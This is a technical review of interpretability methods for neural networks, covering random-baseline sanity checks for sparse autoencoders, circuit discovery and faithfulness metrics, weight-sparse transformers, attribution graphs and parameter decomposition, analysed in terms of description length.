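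These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, matched to data | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
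| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder, matched to data | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

"Matched to data" means the random vectors have the same covariance as real activations. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88 (0.87 in the abstract).

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures use the best baseline on each test. The 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from a soft-frozen one, and no single baseline does well on every test. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with three seeds each, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. So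 "match" is too strong, although the gaps are smaller than one would expect if these tests measured whether an SAE had found the model's features.

The baselines are also only partly random. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the frozen-decoder baseline has a fully trained encoder. Freezing the encoder is the stricter control for interpretability, and only about 30% of the features in that baseline scored above 0.7.

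The soft-frozen decoder has a different loophole. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of 0.02. Training can still move a vector to a cosine of 0.6 with a feature while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random start having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. That rules out close matches, but 0.6 is still far above the cosine expected from a random direction. They also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, explained variance fell to 0.691, one-feature probing to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

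The editing scores for the other two layers are nearly useless, because trained SAEs score 0.51 to 0.53 and an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 (the average of 0 for the target fact and 1 for the others). In Llama, one frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485.

Description length separates the dictionaries more clearly, and it also counts something in favour of the random ones. A receiver can regenerate uniform random directions from a seed, so that dictionary takes almost no bits to send, whereas the trained one takes 1.36 billion at 8 bits per number. But its larger error needs a longer correction. If the two errors are spread over the dimensions in a similar way, the difference is

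2,304 × ½ log₂(0.570 / 0.148) ≈ 2,240 bits per token.

After about 600,000 tokens, the trained dictionary therefore shortens the code by more than the dictionary itself adds to the description length. Training clearly produces a better code, but the sanity checks cast doubt on the further claim that good scores show the entries to be the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues criticise how people evaluate SAEs and say explicitly that their results are not a verdict on SAEs.

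### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version had the weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the *embeddings*, the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

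They trained a TopK SAE on each and sampled 100 features per SAE. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each feature, then judged whether highlighted tokens in new passages fitted the description. The control scored close to chance. The randomised models scored much more like the trained one, particularly at the larger sizes, and their reconstruction metrics were similar. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave the same pattern.

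In one randomised model, one feature responds to the word "small" and another to "tasks". Random weights still turn the same token into similar activations, so an SAE can pick out individual words, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. This entropy rises in later layers of the trained models. It tends to be lower in the randomised models, whose features don't become more complex with depth.

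A high explanation score therefore means that a description predicts when a feature is active, not that the model learned the feature in training or uses it. An average over many features is especially weak evidence, since single-word features can make the average high. The result doesn't make the individual descriptions false, since a feature described as responding to "small" does respond to "small". It also doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that it does.

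### General features with holes

An SAE can also reconstruct activations accurately with features that misdescribe the concepts involved. Suppose a dictionary has features for "animal" and "bird". Both should be active on a token about a sparrow. But if the "bird" direction already includes the "animal" direction, "bird" alone gives the same reconstruction, and the SAE can leave "animal" inactive. Chanin and colleagues documented this problem, called *absorption*, in which a general feature is inactive where a more specific one is active.

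With animals on 10% of tokens and birds on 2%, as before, absorption shortens the code by 0.066 bits per token. But someone who uses the "animal" feature to find text about animals misses one case in five, and can't tell this from the feature's activity alone. Recording the exception takes only 14.6 bits in a dictionary of 25,000 features, but somebody has to discover it first, and a general feature might have dozens of exceptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues' tree-shaped code is slightly shorter still and doesn't miss these cases.

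### Weekdays and years

Other concepts don't fit a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for concepts such as dates, colours and temperatures lie along smooth curves or surfaces, called *manifolds*. The weekdays, for example, form a loop. Moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the shape affects behaviour.

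An SAE can represent a loop compactly, with a few directions that span it, or it can *tile* the loop, with a separate feature for each stretch. For a perfect circle, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart describe every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. If only one feature may be active at a time, N evenly spaced features leave an average error of about (π/N)²/3, so reducing the error to 1% takes 18 features. The error keeps falling as N grows, which is why *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that curvature alone doesn't explain the constant c.

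For Llama's 4,096-number activations, the 15 extra features take about 490,000 bits at 8 bits per number. But each message lists one feature instead of two, which saves 22 bits in a dictionary of 32,768 features with 7-bit strengths. After the concept has appeared about 22,000 times, tiling gives the shorter code overall, though with that 1% error. Favouring short messages therefore favours the dictionary that hides the circle.

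Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. In most of these, many partly redundant features shared each manifold, and reconstruction kept improving until the number of features was well beyond the number of directions the shape required. This *dilution* can lengthen the messages as well as the dictionary. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which activate every ten years, and others for the decade. This is economical, since ten of each would cover a century, but inspecting a single feature, such as the one for years ending in 7, won't reveal that the years form a timeline.

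### What training adds

Bhalla and colleagues think many of the negative results come from reading features one at a time when only groups of them have a clear meaning. The probing scores give this some support, because in five of the six combinations of SAE type and layer, the trained SAE's lead over the best frozen baseline is wider with five features than with one. Korznikov and colleagues read the same gaps, of 3.0% to 7.9%, as evidence against this explanation, because a dictionary with real collective structure should outperform the baseline by more.

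Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tend to activate together or to exclude each other. Without labels, they recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found one they hadn't looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They call the method a workaround because features with mixed meanings blur the groups. They didn't run it on a frozen dictionary.

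Comparisons with a random baseline are more useful here. Heap and colleagues found that only trained models had features that respond to many different tokens and still have accurate descriptions. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues' work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They caution that chess differs from language, because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Features also recur across seeds at different rates in trained and untrained models.

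*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the frozen decoder as a routine control. At an L0 of 16, trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained on one set of satellite vectors, compared with 22% for the frozen decoder. On another set, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. These gaps are proportionally larger than the one in Gemma, where the trained SAE left 15% unexplained and the better frozen decoder left 43%. Learned directions can therefore matter a great deal for reconstruction, which was also the only test in the sanity checks on which trained SAEs always did better.

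## Circuits as short descriptions of single behaviours

Unlike a dictionary of features, a circuit usually covers only one narrow behaviour, and some circuits are tiny. In one small model that writes Python code, nine connections are enough to close a string with the right quotation mark. So far, circuits this small come from simple tasks and from models that researchers trained to have them. Each circuit describes the model only while the rest of the network stays at fixed values, so a collection of circuits doesn't necessarily describe the whole model.

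### From a task to a circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model performs *indirect object identification* (IOI) in GPT-2, and Wang and colleagues worked it out by hand in 2022. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the task and the usual way of finding such circuits. The prompts are sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should end in "Mary". Contrasting prompts use the same templates with three different names, so no name is the right answer. Because the grammar and setting stay the same, comparing the two kinds of prompt isolates the part of the computation that depends on who did what.

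The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are usually *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and *MLPs* (multi-layer perceptrons), blocks of neurons that process one token at a time. Each component adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which all later components read, so each component has an edge to every later one. To score an edge, a researcher replaces its signal with the signal from a contrasting prompt and measures how much the output changes. Conmy and colleagues automated this in 2023 with ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and drops every edge whose replacement makes little difference. Methods that need less compute estimate the effects from gradients or train an on/off switch for each part.

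The remaining circuit then has to pass two tests. The behaviour should persist when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit (*sufficiency*) and break down when they ablate only the circuit (*necessity*). A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second if the network has a backup mechanism.

### Nine connections in bits

If a network has E edges and the circuit uses k of them, naming the circuit takes

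log₂ (E choose k) bits.

The receiver also needs the strength of each edge and an explanation of what each node does.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which almost all weights are zero. One circuit they found closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and 9 edges, each a single nonzero weight. One neuron in an early MLP is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching mark.

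Suppose the model has ten million nonzero weights, which is plausible, and each node has an 80-character label. Well-compressed English takes roughly one bit per character, so each label takes about 80 bits.

| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which 9 of the 10 million edges | 191 |
| Nine weights at 16 bits each | 144 |
| Labels for 12 nodes | 960 |
| Total | 1,295 |

Words make up most of the description. The number of bits needed to name the circuit falls to 28 for someone who already knows which neurons and attention channels matter, because those have only 41 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues see this low number as a hopeful sign that people could find such circuits without starting from a task.

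In dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text, circuits for the same tasks are about 16 times larger on average. At that ratio, a 9-edge circuit becomes a 144-edge circuit, which takes about 2,520 bits to name from the same pool. If the labels grow in proportion, the total is about 20,000 bits.

Coarser parts make a circuit look shorter. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so naming one takes about 7 bits, but each head contains nearly 200,000 weights, and a label such as "copies the name" doesn't explain how they produce that behaviour. Finer parts can make a circuit very long. According to Gao and colleagues, the circuits that Marks and colleagues built from SAE features need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour.

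### Size against faithfulness

A plot of faithfulness against circuit size starts at chance for an empty circuit and ends at a perfect score for the whole network, but neither of these explains the behaviour. A good circuit gets most of the way from chance to a perfect score with few edges. Gao and colleagues hold faithfulness fixed and compare sizes, usually by looking for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. On a two-way choice, such a circuit reduces the loss from 1 bit to about 0.22 bits. They can make circuits as accurate as they like by adding edges.

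The curve also depends on what can count as a part of the circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a better trade-off when an edge can belong to the circuit at some token positions and not at others. Counting edges slightly overstates this gain, because specifying one of 15 positions for each edge takes up to 3.9 extra bits.

The height of the curve also depends on how researchers ablate. Miller and colleagues list six choices: the size of the parts; whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths; what to put in place of the original signal; which token positions to change; whether to destroy the right signal or restore it in a corrupted run; and whether to intervene inside or outside the circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

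For IOI, the usual score is the share of the *logit difference* between the right and wrong names that the circuit recovers. A logit is the value a model gives a token before converting these values into probabilities. Wang and colleagues reported 87% when they ablated nodes at the token positions outside their circuit, replacing their activations with averages over contrasting prompts. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. Scores were lower with activations from a single contrasting prompt than with averages, and lower when ablating at every position than at specific ones. Ablating edges at specific positions, which fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis best, gave a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

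A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 138%. Scores also vary widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit behaves unlike the model on many prompts.

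A toy example from Miller and colleagues suggests that the correct circuit itself depends on the ablation method, so these are not just measurement problems. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing that signal with the one from another input changes nothing, since positions are the same for every input, so the edge drops out of the circuit. But replacing it with zeros destroys the positions, so the edge has to stay. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms on this model, and all three seemed to fall short because the reference circuit was based on replacing signals with zeros, while the algorithms used signals from other inputs. With a reference circuit that matched the ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

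The ablation is part of the description. Averages over IOI-like prompts preserve what those prompts have in common, including that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute that information. Gao and colleagues average over all their training text, which is stricter because it removes facts specific to the task. Their 1,295-bit circuit still relies on constants from the frozen parts, so a receiver would need those constants too.

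### Training models to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues get small circuits by changing how they train the model. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The permitted number of nonzero weights shrinks over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. They also keep only the largest quarter of each set of activations. With so few connections, it is harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

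The test tasks were 20 simple choices in Python, such as whether a variable holds a string or a set, or whether one bracket or two should close a list. For each task, the pruning method learns which nodes to keep, and it keeps the same nodes for every prompt. Ablating the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits also passed a test of necessity.

The strongest evidence for these circuits is a correct prediction about how the full model fails. The bracket-counting circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full, unpruned model does start closing nested lists with one bracket instead of two when they get long. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also causes errors. The long-list attack also works on dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence than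 a high faithfulness score because nobody fitted the circuit to those inputs.

However, the researchers examined only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and they chose tasks that looked simple. Drori (2026) replicated the main results in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but argues that the circuits may differ from the model's true computations. The pruning objective rewards a circuit for giving the right answer with few nodes, so pruning could find a part of the network that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues accept that average-value ablation is an imperfect test and would prefer a version of *causal scrubbing*, which tests whether signals can be swapped wherever the explanation implies that they are interchangeable. The strict form of causal scrubbing separates every path from input to output, and Miller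 and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

For a model of a given size, having fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but each doubling of the number of possible positions adds one bit to the description of where each nonzero weight is. Training sparse models has not yet worked well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

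The proposed way around this is a *bridge*, a pair of maps that translate between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse model at the same layer. Joint training pushes the sparse model to match the dense one's computation, so that a run can start in one and finish in the other. In the first of two experiments, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code ends in a colon had a weaker effect. The two edits show that the models share some signals, but the dense model could still have a different circuit.

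Sparsity alone may not be enough, either. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed weights from vision transformers after training. The pruned models' circuits had about 2.5 times fewer edges, but the models were not systematically easier to interpret.

### Single weights and sparse factors

A weight that does one thing in the string-closing circuit may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked whether a single description of an individual weight can hold across all the training text. They set one weight to zero, collected the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions that might pick out such tokens. One example returns "true" for a word directly after a quotation mark.

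To test a function, they switched the weight on only where the function was true, and then only where it was false. A good function recovers most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second. If the shares are 80% and 10%, the score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1. The pass mark was 0.75, and the function could be true on at most half of all tokens. These are the percentages of nonzero MLP weights that passed:

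| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large and widens under stricter testing. The abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models. In Pythia, nearly all the descriptions that worked on the original text failed the strictest test, which is a good reason to distrust any description that nobody has tested on new text.

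Describing weights with Python functions does not compress the model. When 1% of a model's weights are nonzero, storing each one takes about 24 bits, 16 for its value and 8 for its position. Even a short Python function is longer than that, and it describes only when the weight matters, not what the weight contributes. About 85% of the nonzero weights in the better model have no reliable description.

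*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the dense model but approximates a weight matrix W by a product AB of two mostly zero matrices. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from and writes to a few places. The units can then go through the usual circuit search. On four tasks in GPT-2, and on subsets of them in larger Qwen models, these circuits needed fewer edges than circuits from two methods that train a replacement for the matrix. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the replacements had nearly the same loss before pruning. The advantage in edge count also held in GPT-2 when the researchers replaced averages with zeros, so the ranking of methods can be more stable than the scores.

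Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more edges, which suggests that sparsity accounts for the lower edge count. But units that feed into an MLP's nonlinear step interact there, so the effect of two together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### Attribution graphs

None of these methods yet gives readable circuits for the varied behaviour of a large commercial model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead explain one output on one prompt at a time. They replace the model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles an SAE except that its features predict the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing their own input. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

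Running the original model with these features in place of its MLPs gives the *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. It chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

To study a particular prompt, the researchers close the remaining gap by hand. They add *error nodes*, which contain whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and they copy the original model's attention patterns as fixed numbers. The outputs then match exactly, but only because the error nodes make up the difference. With the attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear:

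edge strength = activity of the source feature × weight between the two features.

A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active if that input exceeds its threshold. For example, edges of 3.0, 1.2 and −0.4 give an input of 3.8.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, counted over all paths. If A is the table of edge strengths, made positive and scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, the influence over paths of every length is

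A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

A *completeness* score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report that the score falls from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. Picking 55 features out of 10 million takes about 1,000 bits, not counting edges or labels, and the resulting graph explains a single token.

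The dictionary is also very large. If the 18-layer model were 1,000 numbers wide (an assumption), its 10 million features would need about 100 billion numbers, since each feature has one vector for reading and an average of nine for writing. The model would have about 200 million weights, excluding embeddings. Ameisen and colleagues describe training the transcoder as an upfront investment spread over many uses, and its length can be spread over those uses in the same way.

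The method has explained behaviour that earlier circuits couldn't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But they found a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even the published successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The finished diagrams also show groups of features that the researchers put together by hand.

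Some of the failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by looking back for what followed "Aunt" before. This lookup happens in the attention patterns, so the graph shows only that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally". On a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes.

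A short graph can also be wrong. On an example about capital cities, the average path through the cross-layer graph had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues consider the shorter paths an advantage for the reader, but acknowledge that they can hide steps the model takes, such as features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs. Interventions on the original model can expose such errors, but only coarsely so far. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features, the graph's predictions were reasonably good one layer later but got much worse over many layers. The tools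 have nonetheless spread. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is an open library for making these graphs, tested on models with up to 14 billion weights.

### Whether the circuits add up

A catalogue of small circuits could be shorter than the model it describes. At 24 bits per nonzero weight, the ten-million-weight model takes 240 million bits, as many as about 185,000 circuits the size of the string-closing one. But nobody has a list of the behaviours the catalogue would have to cover, and circuits can change even between sets of prompts for the same task.

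The circuits may also fail when an input triggers more than one behaviour. The string-closing circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges around its main parts, and its sufficiency test freezes the signals on the others. When a second behaviour is active, those signals may be far from their averages, and the test does not cover that case. The risk is greater for the bracket-counting circuit, because its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and related parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. Bushnaq and colleagues, working with weights, take a stricter approach and require a description to survive the most damaging ablation of the parts it treats as unused.

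Attribution graphs share fewer features than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. In the codebook formula, this means that s, the share of parts that carry over from one description to the next, can be low even when the model outputs the same word.

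The weights between features don't depend on the prompt, so in principle they could provide a single wiring diagram for all prompts. In practice, most of these connections are hard to read. One reason is *interference*, in which two features are strongly connected but the connection plays no useful part in the model's behaviour. The researchers had more success with two-digit addition, where they could check all 10,000 sums. After they restricted the diagram to features active on those sums, most connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promote answers ending in 5. This diagram describes a whole skill rather than a single prompt, but in the 18-layer model it has 2,931 features.

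Yan and colleagues come closest to covering a whole network with one set of parts. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 with sparse factors, using 26.77 million nonzero weights, less than a third of the original number. After some retraining, the loss was 3.44. This is about the same as the 3.45 they got by training a model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights and over a hundred times more text. The result is a smaller network with more convenient parts, but it still needs explaining. They inspected six of the highest-ranked units in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements.

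## Splitting a network's weights into few active parts

*Parameter decomposition* splits the model's own weights into pieces, whereas attribution graphs follow a computation through features that stand in for its MLPs. The aim is to find a split in which few pieces matter on any one input. In a small language model, about 205 of roughly 10,000 pieces are enough for an average token, with some loss of accuracy. But writing down all the pieces takes about as many numbers as the weights themselves, and a different seed gives rather different pieces.

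### Why start from the weights

A transcoder is usually much wider than the MLP it replaces, so it can compute functions that the MLP can't. It may therefore produce the MLP's outputs in a different way. Bushnaq and colleagues, who decomposed the 67-million-weight model described earlier, point out that splitting the weights into parts avoids this problem, because any combination of the parts is a set of weights that the original network could have had.

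A description of a network's weights is not guaranteed to carry over to unfamiliar text. The parts add up to the weights whatever the input, but the choice of parts and the predictions of which ones matter are both fitted to a sample of text.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all the weights as one long vector and look for vectors that sum to it. In their example, a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single direction in the space of weights implements it. Removing that direction should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

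### Five parts in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The smallest takes five inputs, squeezes them into two hidden numbers and tries to reconstruct them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. W has one column for each of the five inputs, and after training the columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

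Suppose, for illustration, that every column has length 1.2 and every bias is −0.4. If only the first input is active, with value 0.8, its output is 1.44 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.75. The two neighbouring corners are 72 degrees away, so their outputs before the ReLU are 1.44 × 0.8 × 0.309 − 0.4 = −0.04, which the ReLU sets to zero. The outputs of the two far corners are even lower and also become zero, so the network roughly recovers its input.

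Setting the other four columns of W to zero does not change the result. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They sum to W, and an input with one active value needs only one of them. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, produces at most two parts here because W has only two rows.

APD has to find the five parts without being told about the columns. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the top few parts and adjusts them until the output matches the original. One penalty keeps the sum of the parts close to W, and another keeps each part simple.

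The recovered columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones, but were only 89% as long. In the example above, a column that short would give an output of 0.52 instead of 0.75. With 40 inputs and 10 hidden numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the length 94%. APD also found one part per function in a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, although some parts included a little of a second function.

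These results recover the known answers well, but they took careful tuning. Braun and colleagues call training on the five-input network very brittle, and that training needed a change to the attributions that didn't help elsewhere.

### Replacing attribution with ablation

Each APD part is as large as the whole network, so ten thousand parts for the 28 million weights that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed would take 280 billion numbers. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list this size among APD's faults, along with APD's sensitivity to the number of parts it may use and its reliance on gradients, which often give poor estimates of how much a part matters. All three researchers had worked on APD, and two had led it.

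Their stochastic version (SPD) splits each weight matrix into *parameter subcomponents*:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that measures how far the activations point along its read direction v, then writes that amount along its direction u. A weight matrix can be split into more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

A separate network predicts each subcomponent's *causal importance* g on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by

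m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, it can end up anywhere between absent and intact, and the network's output should stay the same regardless. A penalty on g pushes the importances down.

Random draws seldom hit the most damaging combination, however. *Adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which Goodfire, an interpretability company, published with collaborators in April 2026, therefore also searches for values of r that do the most damage and trains against them. These are the requirements and the loss terms that enforce them:

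| Requirement | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts sum to the weights | Squared difference between the sum and the weights | Same | Same, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact |
| Few parts per input | Output error with only the top parts running | Sum of the importances, each raised to a power p | Same |
| Each part is simple | Penalty on the size of its singular values, which favours low rank | Rank one by design | Rank one, plus a penalty on frequent use |
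| Unneeded parts can go in any combination | No term | Output error under random ablation | Output error under random and adversarial ablation |

### Why every combination has to work

Bushnaq and colleagues show that parts which reveal nothing about the network can pass the test if it only removes all unneeded parts at once. Someone could invent one part for every text in the data, each built to give the right output on that text, and add a leftover part that makes the total equal the weights. Each text would then need only one part, and the reconstruction would be perfect. A dictionary with one feature per data point has the same problem, but it describes activations instead of weights.

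The stricter test rules it out because parts marked as unneeded may stay on, and leaving on the parts for other texts would ruin the output.

The same requirement lets explanations of single inputs be combined, which ordinary circuits don't guarantee. If one set of parts explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second, running both sets together should still give the right output on both texts, because the only change for each text is that some parts it doesn't need are also switched on.

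The stricter test can also make a description longer. If part A raises the score of a word by 3 and part B lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important.

The test becomes too strict if taken to its limit. For example, if 1,000 inactive circuits each add noise of either +0.01 or −0.01, the noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of about 0.3. A search that removes only the negative ones can raise the total to about 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same values of r for every text in a batch, to keep it from tailoring them to each text. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

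### A penalty on frequent use

A rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that did one job when the activations pointed along the read direction and another when they pointed the opposite way. The penalty on importance does not favour separating the two jobs, because it is the same for one subcomponent used on 1,000 tokens as for two used on 500 each. VPD therefore adds a penalty of s · log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent used s times, which is 9,967 for the single subcomponent and 8,969 in total for the pair.

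The information-theoretic argument for this formula concerns rounding. Storing a subcomponent's numbers with b bits each leaves an error proportional to 2^(−b). If the harm from an error grows as its n-th power, the total harm over s uses is proportional to s · 2^(−nb). Keeping that below a fixed limit requires

b ≥ (1/n) · log₂ s + constant.

With n = 2, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number. Counting those bits again at every use gives a total number of bits that grows like s · log₂ s.

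That last step assumes that each token's description goes to a new receiver, so the subcomponent's numbers must be sent again each time. In the two-part code, the sender transmits the dictionary only once. Splitting a subcomponent then adds at least 1,536 numbers to the dictionary and saves only a fraction of a bit on each, so the split would usually increase ordinary description length. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

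### 205 subcomponents per token

The VPD language model has four layers and was trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not its embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 remained in use, with an average of 205 needed per token.

Naming those 205 parts as a set takes about 1,440 bits. Together they contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the number of weights, depending on which matrices they come from. The full dictionary contains 15 to 38 million numbers, about as many as the matrices it describes, so the split only reduces how much a reader has to look at for one token.

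The loss depends on which subcomponents run (these figures are in nats, each worth 1.44 bits):

| What runs | Loss | Share of training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

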